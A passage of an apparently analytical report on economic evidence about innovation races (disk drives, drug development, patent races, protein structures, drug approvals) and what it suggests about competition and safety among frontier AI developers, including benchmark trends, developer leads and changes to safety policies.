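The 51 percent estimate depends heavily on the model. Igami inferred the costs of innovating from the firms' behaviour, assuming that managers were rational and looked ahead. The business scholar Clayton Christensen argued instead that leading firms were slow to innovate because they paid too much attention to what their existing customers wanted. Igami's model does not allow for this kind of mistake, so any resulting delay would be attributed to something else.

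Newcomers as a group can also produce most innovations even if each invests less than the incumbent. Gilbert gives the example of an incumbent that invests twice as much as each of eight potential competitors. If a firm's chance of success is proportional to its investment, the incumbent has only a 20 percent chance of making the next innovation.

*Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which uses disk-drive data from 1977 to 1997, finds that leading firms kept their lead once a generation of drives was mature. Small firms tended to license their improvements to others in mature generations, but to sell their own products when they had pioneered a new one. A long period of stable leadership is therefore weak evidence that a leader will survive the next large change in technology.

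### Drug companies: learning from rivals

Drug research gives a company far fewer chances to catch up, and each attempt may take years. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, used internal data on research programmes at ten large drug companies to test whether investment by one company led the others to invest more. Companies may also raise spending together without reacting to each other, for example when a scientific discovery makes a new kind of treatment possible. After accounting for such shared causes, Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak correlation between the companies' investments.

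Cockburn and Henderson also found that a company's research was more productive when its rivals were getting results, which they interpret as evidence of large spillovers. If the companies had been competing for a fixed stock of discoveries, each success by a rival would have left less to find.

Companies may have responded to each other's spending despite the weak correlation. If companies level with a rival invested more in response and companies far behind gave up, the two responses could cancel out on average. Cockburn and Henderson accept that their results can't rule out strategic behaviour. They also studied only large companies, so they may have missed contests with smaller entrants. They received funding from four drug companies and the Sloan Foundation.

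Schroth and Szalay studied who won races for American drug patents from 1975 to 1999, rather than how much each company spent. They found that a company was more likely to win if it had more cash and less likely if its rivals had more. They couldn't observe which companies were racing for each patent, so they predicted this from the companies' earlier patents. The result still suggests that a follower's decision to continue depends on its finances as well as on how far behind it is.

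A rival's failure provides a better test of how companies respond, because nobody chooses when a drug will fail. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 projects between 1997 and 2014, each involving one drug for one disease. All had reached phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works. He compared projects in the six months after a rival's failure with projects of the same age in the same disease area that had no such news recently.

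A drug's failure should encourage the remaining companies if they care mainly about competition, since they have one fewer rival. But it may also show that a biological approach doesn't work. Krieger separated these effects by comparing failures of drugs for the same disease with failures of drugs that acted on the body in the same way.

| Rival drug that failed | Change in the rate at which companies ended their own projects |
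|---|---|
| Same disease, same approach | Up 109% |
| Different disease, same approach | Up 17% |
| Same disease, different approach | No clear change |

Companies ended about 1.2 percent of projects in an average quarter, so an increase of 109 percent brings the rate to about 2.5 percent. Bad news about a shared approach clearly outweighed the benefit of losing a competitor. When a different approach failed, companies became more likely to continue only if they had few competitors. Companies showed no response to phase II failures when their own projects were in phase III, the last stage before approval, presumably because they had better evidence of their own by then.

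Two similar drugs might also fail around the same time for the same reason, without either company learning from the other. Krieger found no significant rise in exits before the rival's announcement, and his other checks gave similar results, so such coincidences probably don't explain most of the effect.

Krieger suggests that companies also start riskier projects when they expect to learn early from rivals' results whether to stop. Projects with an above-average number of rivals using the same approach were about 24 percent more likely to end at any given time. Information from competitors makes it cheaper to try something that will probably fail, whereas in the standard model of spillovers, leaks reduce each firm's research because they help its competitors.

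### Patents filed at almost the same time

Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, searched for modern races like the one between Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who both filed patents for the telephone on 14 February 1876. The US patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so a company can apply without knowing that a rival already has. If an examiner later rejects part of the second application because the first already covers it, researchers can identify both racers from the records.

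Thompson and Kuhn used software to read more than four million documents from patent examiners. They found that 10 to 11 percent of patents were in races. The share was about 16 percent for computers and 5 percent for biotechnology.

They take these close finishes as evidence against models in which a follower drops out as soon as it is slightly behind. But a follower in those models can see that it is behind, and these companies often couldn't. The method also misses any race in which the follower gave up before applying, so although it shows that close finishes are common, it can't show how often followers quit.

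The gap in payoff between winning and losing was also smaller than most models assume. About two thirds of losers still received a patent, although it covered less than they had asked for. Thompson and Kuhn call this "winner takes more".

To estimate the effect of winning, Thompson and Kuhn compared companies that had applied within six months of each other. With so short a gap, chance events such as a lawyer's illness might decide who came first, and the 100 companies with the most patents did win about half of their races. Winners later did 14 percent more research related to the patent, judging by how often their later patents cited it (MIT Sloan 2020). Thompson and Kuhn found no effect on a company's total research spending or profits, since large companies win some races and lose others.

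The 14 percent may be an underestimate. Thompson and Kuhn could compare follow-on research only when both companies received patents, and losers with weak applications had often abandoned them. But the result may reflect legal rights more than momentum. The winner gains more from building on the contested invention because it has the exclusive right to it, while the loser has to find a way around it. A developer that finishes an AI model first doesn't get the right to stop others from building a similar one.

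Hong (2024), in *Beyond the finish line*, also used simultaneous patent applications but found that losers innovated more afterwards than winners. The difference was larger at companies with more short-term investors and with chief executives who had less protection from shareholders. Hong attributes it to pressure on managers after a loss. Losers could do less research on the contested invention, as Thompson and Kuhn found, while doing more elsewhere. But Thompson and Kuhn found no effect on total research spending, so the two studies are hard to reconcile.

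Publishing applications earlier may change these races. From about the end of 2000, US law made most patent applications public after 18 months. Before then, they stayed secret until the patent office granted a patent. In *Patent Publication And Technology Spillovers*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018) expected inventors to file fewer duplicate applications because they would know more about their rivals. They also expected inventors to take smaller steps that built on newly published patents, so total invention could rise or fall. The 2023 version reports fewer abandoned applications, less overlap between the most similar patents, and increased research spending at companies in fields where patents had previously taken longest to appear. In this case, seeing rivals' work seems to have reduced duplication without reducing overall effort.

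### The inverted U

The studies of disk drives and drugs each cover one industry. Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues compared many industries in a 2005 paper, using about 300 British companies from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how close prices were to costs, and innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. As competition increased, innovation first rose and then fell.

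In this explanation, two firms are either level or one step apart. Tougher competition gives level firms more reason to pull ahead but gives a firm that is behind less reason to catch up. The total effect depends on how much time firms spend in each position. The table illustrates this with made-up hazard rates, assuming that a leader waits until its rival catches up.

| Competition | Yearly rate at which each level firm advances | Yearly rate at which a laggard catches up | Share of time level | Total advances per year |
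|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.40 | 80% | 0.16 |
| Moderate | 0.15 | 0.30 | 50% | 0.30 |
| Intense | 0.30 | 0.10 | 14% | 0.17 |

When competition is weak, firms are level most of the time, so strengthening their incentive to pull ahead speeds up innovation considerably. When competition is intense, one firm soon takes the lead, and for most of the time after that the other has little incentive to catch up. Intense competition can therefore slow innovation across an industry, even though it makes firms work harder when they are level.

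The inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation has not held up reliably in other studies. Gilbert describes how Levin and colleagues found one in American industries in 1985, with innovation peaking where the four largest firms had about 50 to 60 percent of the market. It became much weaker once they accounted for each industry's technological opportunity and how easily firms could protect their inventions. In 2012 Juan Correa reanalysed the British data from the 2005 paper and found that innovation rose with competition until the early 1980s, but found no clear relationship afterwards. In 2013 Aamir Hashmi found a slightly negative relationship in American data.

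There is better evidence that competition affects leaders and laggards differently than that there is an ideal amount of competition. Aghion and colleagues found in 2009 that when foreign competitors entered an industry, British firms near the technological frontier innovated more, while firms far from it innovated less. A laboratory experiment by Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues gave similar results.

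### Disk drives, drugs and AI

| Study | Prediction | Finding | Industry | Type of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lerner | Followers try harder | Followers innovated more than leaders | Disk drives | Frequent, measurable steps |
| Carroll and colleagues | Laggards quit quickly | Laggards lasted longer than expected, and followers often overtook leaders | Disk drives | Frequent steps of random size |
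| Igami | Incumbents delay to protect old profits | Incumbents moved about two years later than newcomers | Disk drives | Foreseeable changes of product generation |
| Cockburn and Henderson | Firms match rivals' spending | Spending was only weakly correlated | Drugs | Rare, uncertain successes |
| Krieger | A rival's failure encourages the others | Firms quit more often if they shared the failed approach | Drugs | Sudden news from trials |
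| Thompson and Kuhn | Followers quit once they are behind | Close finishes were common, and winners did more related research | Many | Mixed, with a payoff jump for filing first |
| Hong | Losing leads to more innovation | Losers innovated more than winners | Leading technology firms | Mixed, with a payoff jump for filing first |
| Aghion, Bloom and colleagues | Level firms try hardest, and laggards lose heart | Innovation rose and then fell with competition, but later studies disagree | Many | Mixed |

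A disk-drive maker that fell behind had a good idea of what to do next. The leader's drive was on sale, which proved that the higher density was possible, and a comparable drive would still find buyers. A drug company that is behind may not know whether the drug it is developing works. Finding out can take years, and a rival's patent may keep the company out of the market even if it succeeds. It therefore makes sense for the drug company to respond more to news about the technology than to its position in the race.

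Frontier AI is more like disk drives in these respects. Developers release new models every few months and publish their scores, and a developer can sell a model that isn't the best. Rivals also learn from each release that a capability is within reach. So a developer that is slightly behind will probably keep investing, and the lead may change often.

*Is AI like disk drives*, a forum post about Lerner's findings, suggests that if challengers do most of the innovating, we should expect a close race. No developer, not even the leader, would then have the time and money for the "alignment tax", the extra work of making an AI system safe. A reply to the post argues that competitors who fall far behind tend to give up, which could leave the leader with something like a monopoly, but that it is hard to say how large the gap would have to be.

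The comparison is weakest on cost. Staying at the frontier of AI takes far more money than staying in the disk-drive business did, so a follower that could still catch up might leave because its investors stop funding it. A developer that depends on a single line of models also has more at stake in each race than the large companies that Thompson and Kuhn studied. Losing could change its total research spending, whereas losing one patent race did not change theirs.

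Drug development is a better guide to what happens when developers try an uncertain new research method. Krieger's results suggest that if one developer's expensive attempt failed, rivals using the same method would become more likely to abandon it, rather than speed up to exploit the failure. But rivals can only react to failures they hear about, and an AI developer can often keep a failed training run to itself, whereas drug companies usually announce failed trials promptly.

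## Field studies of quality: whether racing produces worse work

Economists can count patents and product launches, but they can rarely tell whether a company did careless work to finish first. Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules, is an exception. Teams compete to publish the shape of the same protein, and a public database includes quality scores for nearly every result. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to test whether competition makes scientists hurry and do worse work.

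### When to stop and publish

Hill and Stein start from a model much like the researcher's dilemma of Bobtcheff and colleagues, with each extra month of work improving a project less than the last. A scientist doesn't know whether a rival is working on the same problem, or when the rival began. The first to publish earns W for each unit of the project's value and the second earns L, which can be well above zero. In equilibrium, Hill and Stein show, each scientist works for m years, where

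Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(W − L) / (D × (2W − g(W − L)))

Q(m) is the quality of the work after m years, so the left-hand side is the proportional rate at which quality improves with more time. r is the interest rate, g is the chance that a rival has also started, and D is the largest possible gap in years between their starting dates.

A scientist with no rival works until the rate of improvement falls to the interest rate. A rival makes her stop sooner, unless first and second place earn the same.

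The project's importance doesn't appear in the formula. Doubling both rewards has no direct effect, because rushing then spoils work worth twice as much. But important projects attract more scientists, which raises g, so Hill and Stein predict that scientists will rush most on the most important questions. Unlike the scientist's losses, an AI developer's losses in a catastrophe needn't grow with the prize, so a larger prize can give it more reason to rush even if no new rival appears.

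In the model, the payoff jumps at the finish, but research does not advance in jumps once a project is under way. Hill and Stein caution that rushing might not lower quality in a field where quality comes from unpredictable breakthroughs.

### Scoring protein structures

To find a protein's shape, scientists usually grow it into a crystal, fire X-rays at the crystal and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. More time can bring better crystals and a better fit. Journals require scientists to deposit the result in the Protein Data Bank, which calculates or checks three measures of quality: how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the model fits data left out of the fitting, and how many of the protein's bond angles are implausible. Hill and Stein combined these measures into one index. Scientists can't manipulate the scores, and the scores don't depend on how interesting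 the protein is.

Hill and Stein then estimated each structure's "potential" by predicting its citations from facts known before anyone had solved it, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. The predictions are rough and explain about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank. Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

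High-potential structures were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a priority race, where a second team deposits the same protein before the first team's result becomes public. The base rate was 6 percent, so this is an increase of about 60 percent. Scientists finished high-potential structures two and a half months sooner, against a typical time of 1.8 years, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. A drop of that size would move a structure from the middle of the quality ranking to roughly the bottom quarter.

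Among structures from the same lead scientist, high-potential ones were still about half a standard deviation worse, so careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins doesn't fully explain the result. The difference in time, however, was no longer statistically significant. The measure of time starts when scientists collect the X-ray data, so it leaves out the months they spend growing crystals.

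### Rushed or just difficult?

The gap in quality might exist because important proteins are harder to solve. Larger proteins have worse scores, but adjusting for size reduces the gap by only about 10 percent.

Hill and Stein's better test uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four fifths for other labs, so they have less to gain from being first. If difficulty explained the whole pattern, quality should fall by the same amount in both kinds of lab as potential rises.

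Structural-genomics groups and other labs did work of similar quality on the least important proteins. On proteins with more potential, quality fell by about 0.26 standard deviations in the structural-genomics groups and 0.65 in the other labs. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4, to competition. The structural-genomics groups also spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, while the other labs spent less time on them.

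Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a conservative estimate, since the structural-genomics groups may also care a little about priority. But these groups also list nearly twice as many authors per structure as ordinary labs, and they take about 0.6 years on average, compared with 1.7 for ordinary labs, partly because they seldom write a paper. If their methods give steadier results on every kind of protein, the comparison would exaggerate the effect of competition.

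A survey experiment avoids this problem by assigning competition at random. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that it would probably appear in a leading journal, and others that it would appear in a mid-ranking one. The first group put the chance of a rival at 72 percent, and the second at 57 percent. In a separate question, some read that a rival was very unlikely (less than a 10 percent chance), and others that one was almost certain (more than 90 percent). Those told that a rival was very unlikely said they would take 17 months to finish, and those told that one was almost certain said 11 months.

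The scientists also said which of six checks they would do before submitting, such as repeating the key experiments or reviewing their code. Their average score on these checks was only 3.4 percent lower when a rival was likely, with the clearest drop in running additional experiments. Hill and Stein put the same questions to scientists in other fields, from ecology to optics, and received 8,237 usable responses in all. Competition shortened the planned time in every field and lowered the check score in nearly all of them.

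Scientists said they would cut a third of the schedule but hardly any of the checks, perhaps because they would work longer hours or didn't want to admit to carelessness. They might also do every check less thoroughly, which these answers wouldn't show. An AI company under pressure could likewise run every safety test less thoroughly, so a complete list of tests is weak evidence that nobody rushed them.

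### How much the loser keeps

In the model, how much teams rush depends on how much smaller the second team's reward is. Hill and Stein (2025) measured this difference in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, using 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. In each race, the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public, so both teams had finished the main work.

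Losing a race made a team 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish, from a base of 88 percent, and about 20 percent less likely to publish in a top-ten journal. The losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning paper. The loser therefore got 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations, whereas in many models of patent races the loser gets nothing. Most of the citation gap is explained by which journals published the papers, since losing papers received only about 4 percent fewer citations than winning papers in the same journal.

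The reward for finishing first also depends on the size of the lead. In Hill and Stein's (2023) draft of *Scooped!*, a team that came second by less than a month lost no citations, while a team that came second by eight months lost about half. Some of that difference may reflect which teams took longer to publish, but the pattern still suggests that the reward rises gradually with the lead.

Scientists think losing a race is much worse than it is, and much more likely. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27 percent, when the actual figure was about 3 percent. They expected to lose 59 percent of their citations if that happened.

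An example using the formula above shows how much these beliefs could matter. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that a rival has started, the starting dates differ by at most a year, and the interest rate is 5 percent a year. Suppose also that each four months of work halves the remaining gap to perfect quality.

| Reward for second place | Months of work | Quality (perfect = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
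| Same as first place | 22 | 98% |
| 79% of the winner's (measured from citations) | 16 | 94% |
| 41% of the winner's (what scientists expect) | 12 | 87% |
| Nothing | 9 | 78% |

A 21 percent gap between first and second place is enough to cut working time by more than a quarter. Quality falls much less, because the last months of work add the least to it. If scientists act on the loss they expect from finishing second, they work another four months less and quality falls by another seven points.

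So a race doesn't have to be winner-take-all for people to cut corners. An AI developer that would keep most of its customers after coming second might still shorten its testing, especially if its executives overestimate what they would lose. However, citations to one paper are only part of what a scientist can lose. Scientists who lost a race received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, and the newcomers among them received 34 percent fewer.

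Winning structures were no worse than losing ones, with almost identical average resolution (the measure of detail in the X-ray data). This fits the model, in which both teams hurry equally and chance decides who finishes first. Comparing winners with losers would therefore be a poor way to look for corner-cutting.

Teams that learned they had lost before depositing their own structure behaved differently. They took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that lost later, and tended to add more structures and more analysis of what the protein does. With first place gone, they had less reason to hurry and more reason to offer something new. (Teams that gave up entirely at this stage don't appear in the data, so the typical response may have been less constructive.)

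### Repairing rushed work

Other scientists later improved many of the rushed structures. Hill and Stein estimate that these later versions closed about 75 percent of the gap between the original structures and what structural-genomics groups would have produced. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average to appear. This delay can slow drug development, because a rough structure may show what a protein does but be too imprecise for designing a drug that binds to it.

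Repair is expensive because it usually means growing a new crystal and starting again. Hill and Stein count the cost of the rushed version as waste, because nobody would have needed it if the first team had worked carefully. They multiplied the number of repeated structures (18,963 to 54,816, depending on the definition) by a cost of $80,000 to $160,000 each, for a total of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

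The upper figure probably overstates the damage from racing. It counts every repeated structure, including those no better than the original, and scientists also return to a known protein for other reasons, such as to see how it binds a drug. Even the lower figure includes improvements that better equipment would have made possible anyway. But neither figure includes losses from the delay.

Some AI failures, like a poor protein structure, can be corrected later. For example, a developer can fix a model that gives bad medical advice after releasing it, though the developer and its users will have suffered some harm. The same amount of haste could do far more harm if it led to an irreversible catastrophe.

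That difference also affects the incentive to hurry. A scientist who publishes a poor structure still gets most of the credit, and others have to fix it. A developer whose system caused a catastrophe would suffer from it too, so it has a selfish reason to be careful that structural biologists lack. The protein evidence is therefore a better guide to how developers treat ordinary flaws than to how they would treat a danger they believed could destroy them.

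Structural biologists also saw little of their rivals' work in progress, whereas AI developers can see each other's releases, though not everything they are building. It is hard to say whether this makes AI developers rush more or less. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, seeing a rival's progress makes both sides publish sooner. But rivals who can see each other's progress can also agree to slow down and check that the agreement is being kept.

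By custom, early structural biologists usually left a protein alone once another team announced that it had grown crystals of it. In Hill and Stein's model, a rule like this removes the harmful part of the race and keeps the useful part. Getting started is uncertain, so it helps to have several teams trying, but once one has succeeded, a second team adds only pressure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Frontier AI has few developers, which should make a similar custom easier to enforce, but each would have to leave its rival a much larger prize.

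### Drug approvals before holidays

A poor protein structure rarely hurts anyone directly. Drug approvals provide evidence on haste and physical harm, although the people hurrying are regulators, who have no rival to beat. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and just before major national holidays. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, December accounted for 18.6 percent of approvals, more than twice what an even spread across the year would give.

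Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of serious harm, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the link was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most. Cohen and colleagues think regulators review applications less strictly when they want to finish them before a break. Because countries have different holidays, a single seasonal cause is unlikely to explain all the surges. But nobody assigned drugs to dates at random, so the drugs approved in a surge may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected safety.

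The evidence on legal deadlines is more contested. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that American drugs approved just before a legal deadline later had more safety warnings and withdrawals, but Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute their analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*.

Some proposals would have outside assessors judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Assessors with no stake in the race would not face the pressure Hill and Stein describe, but they could still hurry to finish before a planned launch or the end of the year.

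## The record of frontier AI developers: jumps, leads and safety decisions

Nobody can score AI developers' haste the way Hill and Stein scored protein structures, because developers seldom publish how long they tested a model or which checks they skipped. But benchmark results show roughly how smooth progress has been and how close the developers are to one another, and their safety policies show what they have promised and how those promises have changed.

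### Steady on an index, abrupt on a task

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so the frontier rose by about 1.7 points a month.

The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. Fable 5.2 made about three months' worth of progress in about two months. That is a small research jump, and it may not be a jump at all, since Epoch's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro alone was almost seven points wide. Bogaart and colleagues call Fable 5.2's score "just one data point".

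Over a longer period, the index shows faster growth but no sudden jump. Epoch AI estimates that the index's growth rate rose by 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when developers began to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Progress over the last year looks far more dramatic on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Astra and Opus 5.5 came out in September, so the best score almost doubled in two months.

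This is partly because a project passes or fails as a whole. If each project has 20 parts and the client rejects it when any part is bad, an agent that gets each part right about 83 percent of the time will complete roughly 2.5 percent of projects. At 92.5 percent per part it completes 21 percent of them, and at 95.7 percent just over 41 percent.

The two indices agree quite well if we compare odds of success instead of percentages. Between late 2025 and September 2026, the odds on the Remote Labor Index rose about tenfold while Epoch's index rose 15 points, or a factor of 2.2 for every five points. From September to November, the odds rose by a factor of 2.6 while Epoch's index rose five points. So most of the recent jump in completed projects is about what we would expect from Epoch's steadier index.

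A client who needs a finished project may pay nothing for one that is 90 percent right, so steady research can produce a sudden jump in the developer's payoff. But somebody still has to check the work of an agent that fails on three projects out of five, so the payoff probably arrives over several model generations rather than all at once.

The choice of difficulty level can also make progress look sudden or slow within a single game. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on the strategy game Slay the Spire. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, OpenAI's two best models won 17 and 20 percent of runs, and the others won almost none.

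METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. On METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

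Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He compares time horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with data OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 equals 20 months of progress.

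A constant error of that size would change the date at which AI reaches a given level but not the shape of the curve. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply, which would change the shape. The internal tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so the internal and benchmark horizons may keep diverging even if both are measured correctly.

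### Two accounts of AI speeding up AI research

Google and Anthropic have published quite different findings about whether AI is accelerating their own research. The contents page of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists the finding that "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

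To observers outside Google, Argon looked like a large jump. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives it 53 on the testing firm's index, 23 points more than the last model Google had released outside its cheaper Flash range, over seven months earlier. On Epoch's index, Google's best recent score rose from 157 in early September to 166 in October, a gain that would take more than five months at the frontier's usual pace. This comparison exaggerates the change because the 157 belonged to a Flash model.

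Google's rivals could see only the releases, so its steady internal progress may have affected them like a research jump.

In a late November interview, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in improving its successors was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four of them in five weeks. His account gives a different impression from the October report, but both could be true. The report came out before three of the four releases. AI could also do a growing share of the work while the problems get harder, which would leave the overall pace unchanged.

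*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found a clear acceleration at Anthropic. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. If Anthropic's research has sped up and Google's has not, Anthropic's lead should grow even without a sudden breakthrough.

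Outsiders have difficulty checking how fast a developer is progressing. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is direct evidence that a leading developer worries about its information helping rivals. It also shows that reassuring rivals about a developer's pace can conflict with keeping information from them, because outside evaluators may need to see information that would help those rivals catch up.

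### How far apart the developers are

In October 2026, the three leading American developers were within three points of each other on Epoch's index. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 169, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, a gap of less than two months of progress at the average pace. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then beat the previous record by five points, or about three months of progress.

Even the ranking depends on which index is used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the October scores from Artificial Analysis. Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 55. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.

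Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Other analyses use different tests and find longer lags.

| Open-weight models | Measure | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days |
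| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American model, on 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 177 days |
| Best models, average since January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch's cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |

Kimi's lag grew from 64 to 93 days only because 29 days passed. An open-weight model's lag keeps growing until a better one replaces it, so the lag at release makes followers look closer than they usually are. Public benchmarks may also make them look closer. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found lags of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. Raschka points out a possible error in the other direction, which is that developers may have reached the same scores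 earlier with models they kept private.

Lags this short suggest large spillovers, particularly to Chinese developers, who have much less computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Followers can learn from published research and rivals' releases. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

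American companies and agencies have accused Chinese developers of relying on distillation. The commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, replies that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. He also cites Moonshot's statement that the previous model's gains came from its original design. This weakens the claim that Chinese progress depends entirely on distillation, but distillation could still have contributed, since Moonshot could have used answers collected earlier or from another company's models.

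As AI capabilities spread, so do their dangers. In an Epoch experiment, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by analyzing security fixes that had not yet reached users. If a leading developer withholds a dangerous capability, the rest of the world may gain only about six months to prepare.

These short leads, and the changes in who holds them, fit the earlier comparison with disk-drive makers better than they fit a race that a small lead decides.

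### Promises that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

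The provision resembles models of corner-cutting in which a reckless rival makes a developer's own caution less valuable. Armstrong and colleagues imagined teams gradually lowering their safety in response to each other, and a rule of this kind could start that process. The promise to stay safer than the rival sets a minimum standard, but that standard falls whenever the rival weakens its safeguards.

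Another explanation involves no race. If anybody can already get help with a dangerous task from another company's model, refusing the same help prevents less harm. This argument is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled system adds its own danger.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures, whatever other developers did. Version 3 dropped that commitment. In the new version, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

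This is close to the reasoning in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where a firm expects to lose from the race but would lose more by leaving it. In Gan's simulation, too, restraint by one of three developers achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule does. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can gain by committing to caution, because its competitors then slow down. Anthropic had more than two years to see whether its pledge slowed its competitors, and its decision suggests that it saw too little of this effect.

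Competition may not have been the only reason. Anthropic also found it harder than expected to determine when a model crosses a danger threshold, which made a promise to stop there hard to keep. Governments had not adopted binding rules that might have made one company's policy a standard. A commercial motive is also plausible, since a pause would have cost Anthropic far more in 2026 than in 2023.

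TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. That matches the models in which a developer with a clear lead can take more care. Anthropic itself judges whether both conditions are met. It had the highest public scores by November 2026, so the leadership condition may already hold, depending on how large a lead it has in mind.

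### Speeding up and holding back

In early December 2025, shortly after Google released Gemini 3 to strong reviews, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". He told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising and shopping tools. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model.

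This fits the prediction by Harris and Vickers that a leader works harder when a follower catches up. It also fits the economics of incumbents, because OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users to lose. The episode is weaker evidence of corner-cutting, since the postponed projects were commercial products rather than safety work, and the employees reportedly wanted to make the model better, which need not mean safer. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the extra resources had helped but were not why the model came out that week.

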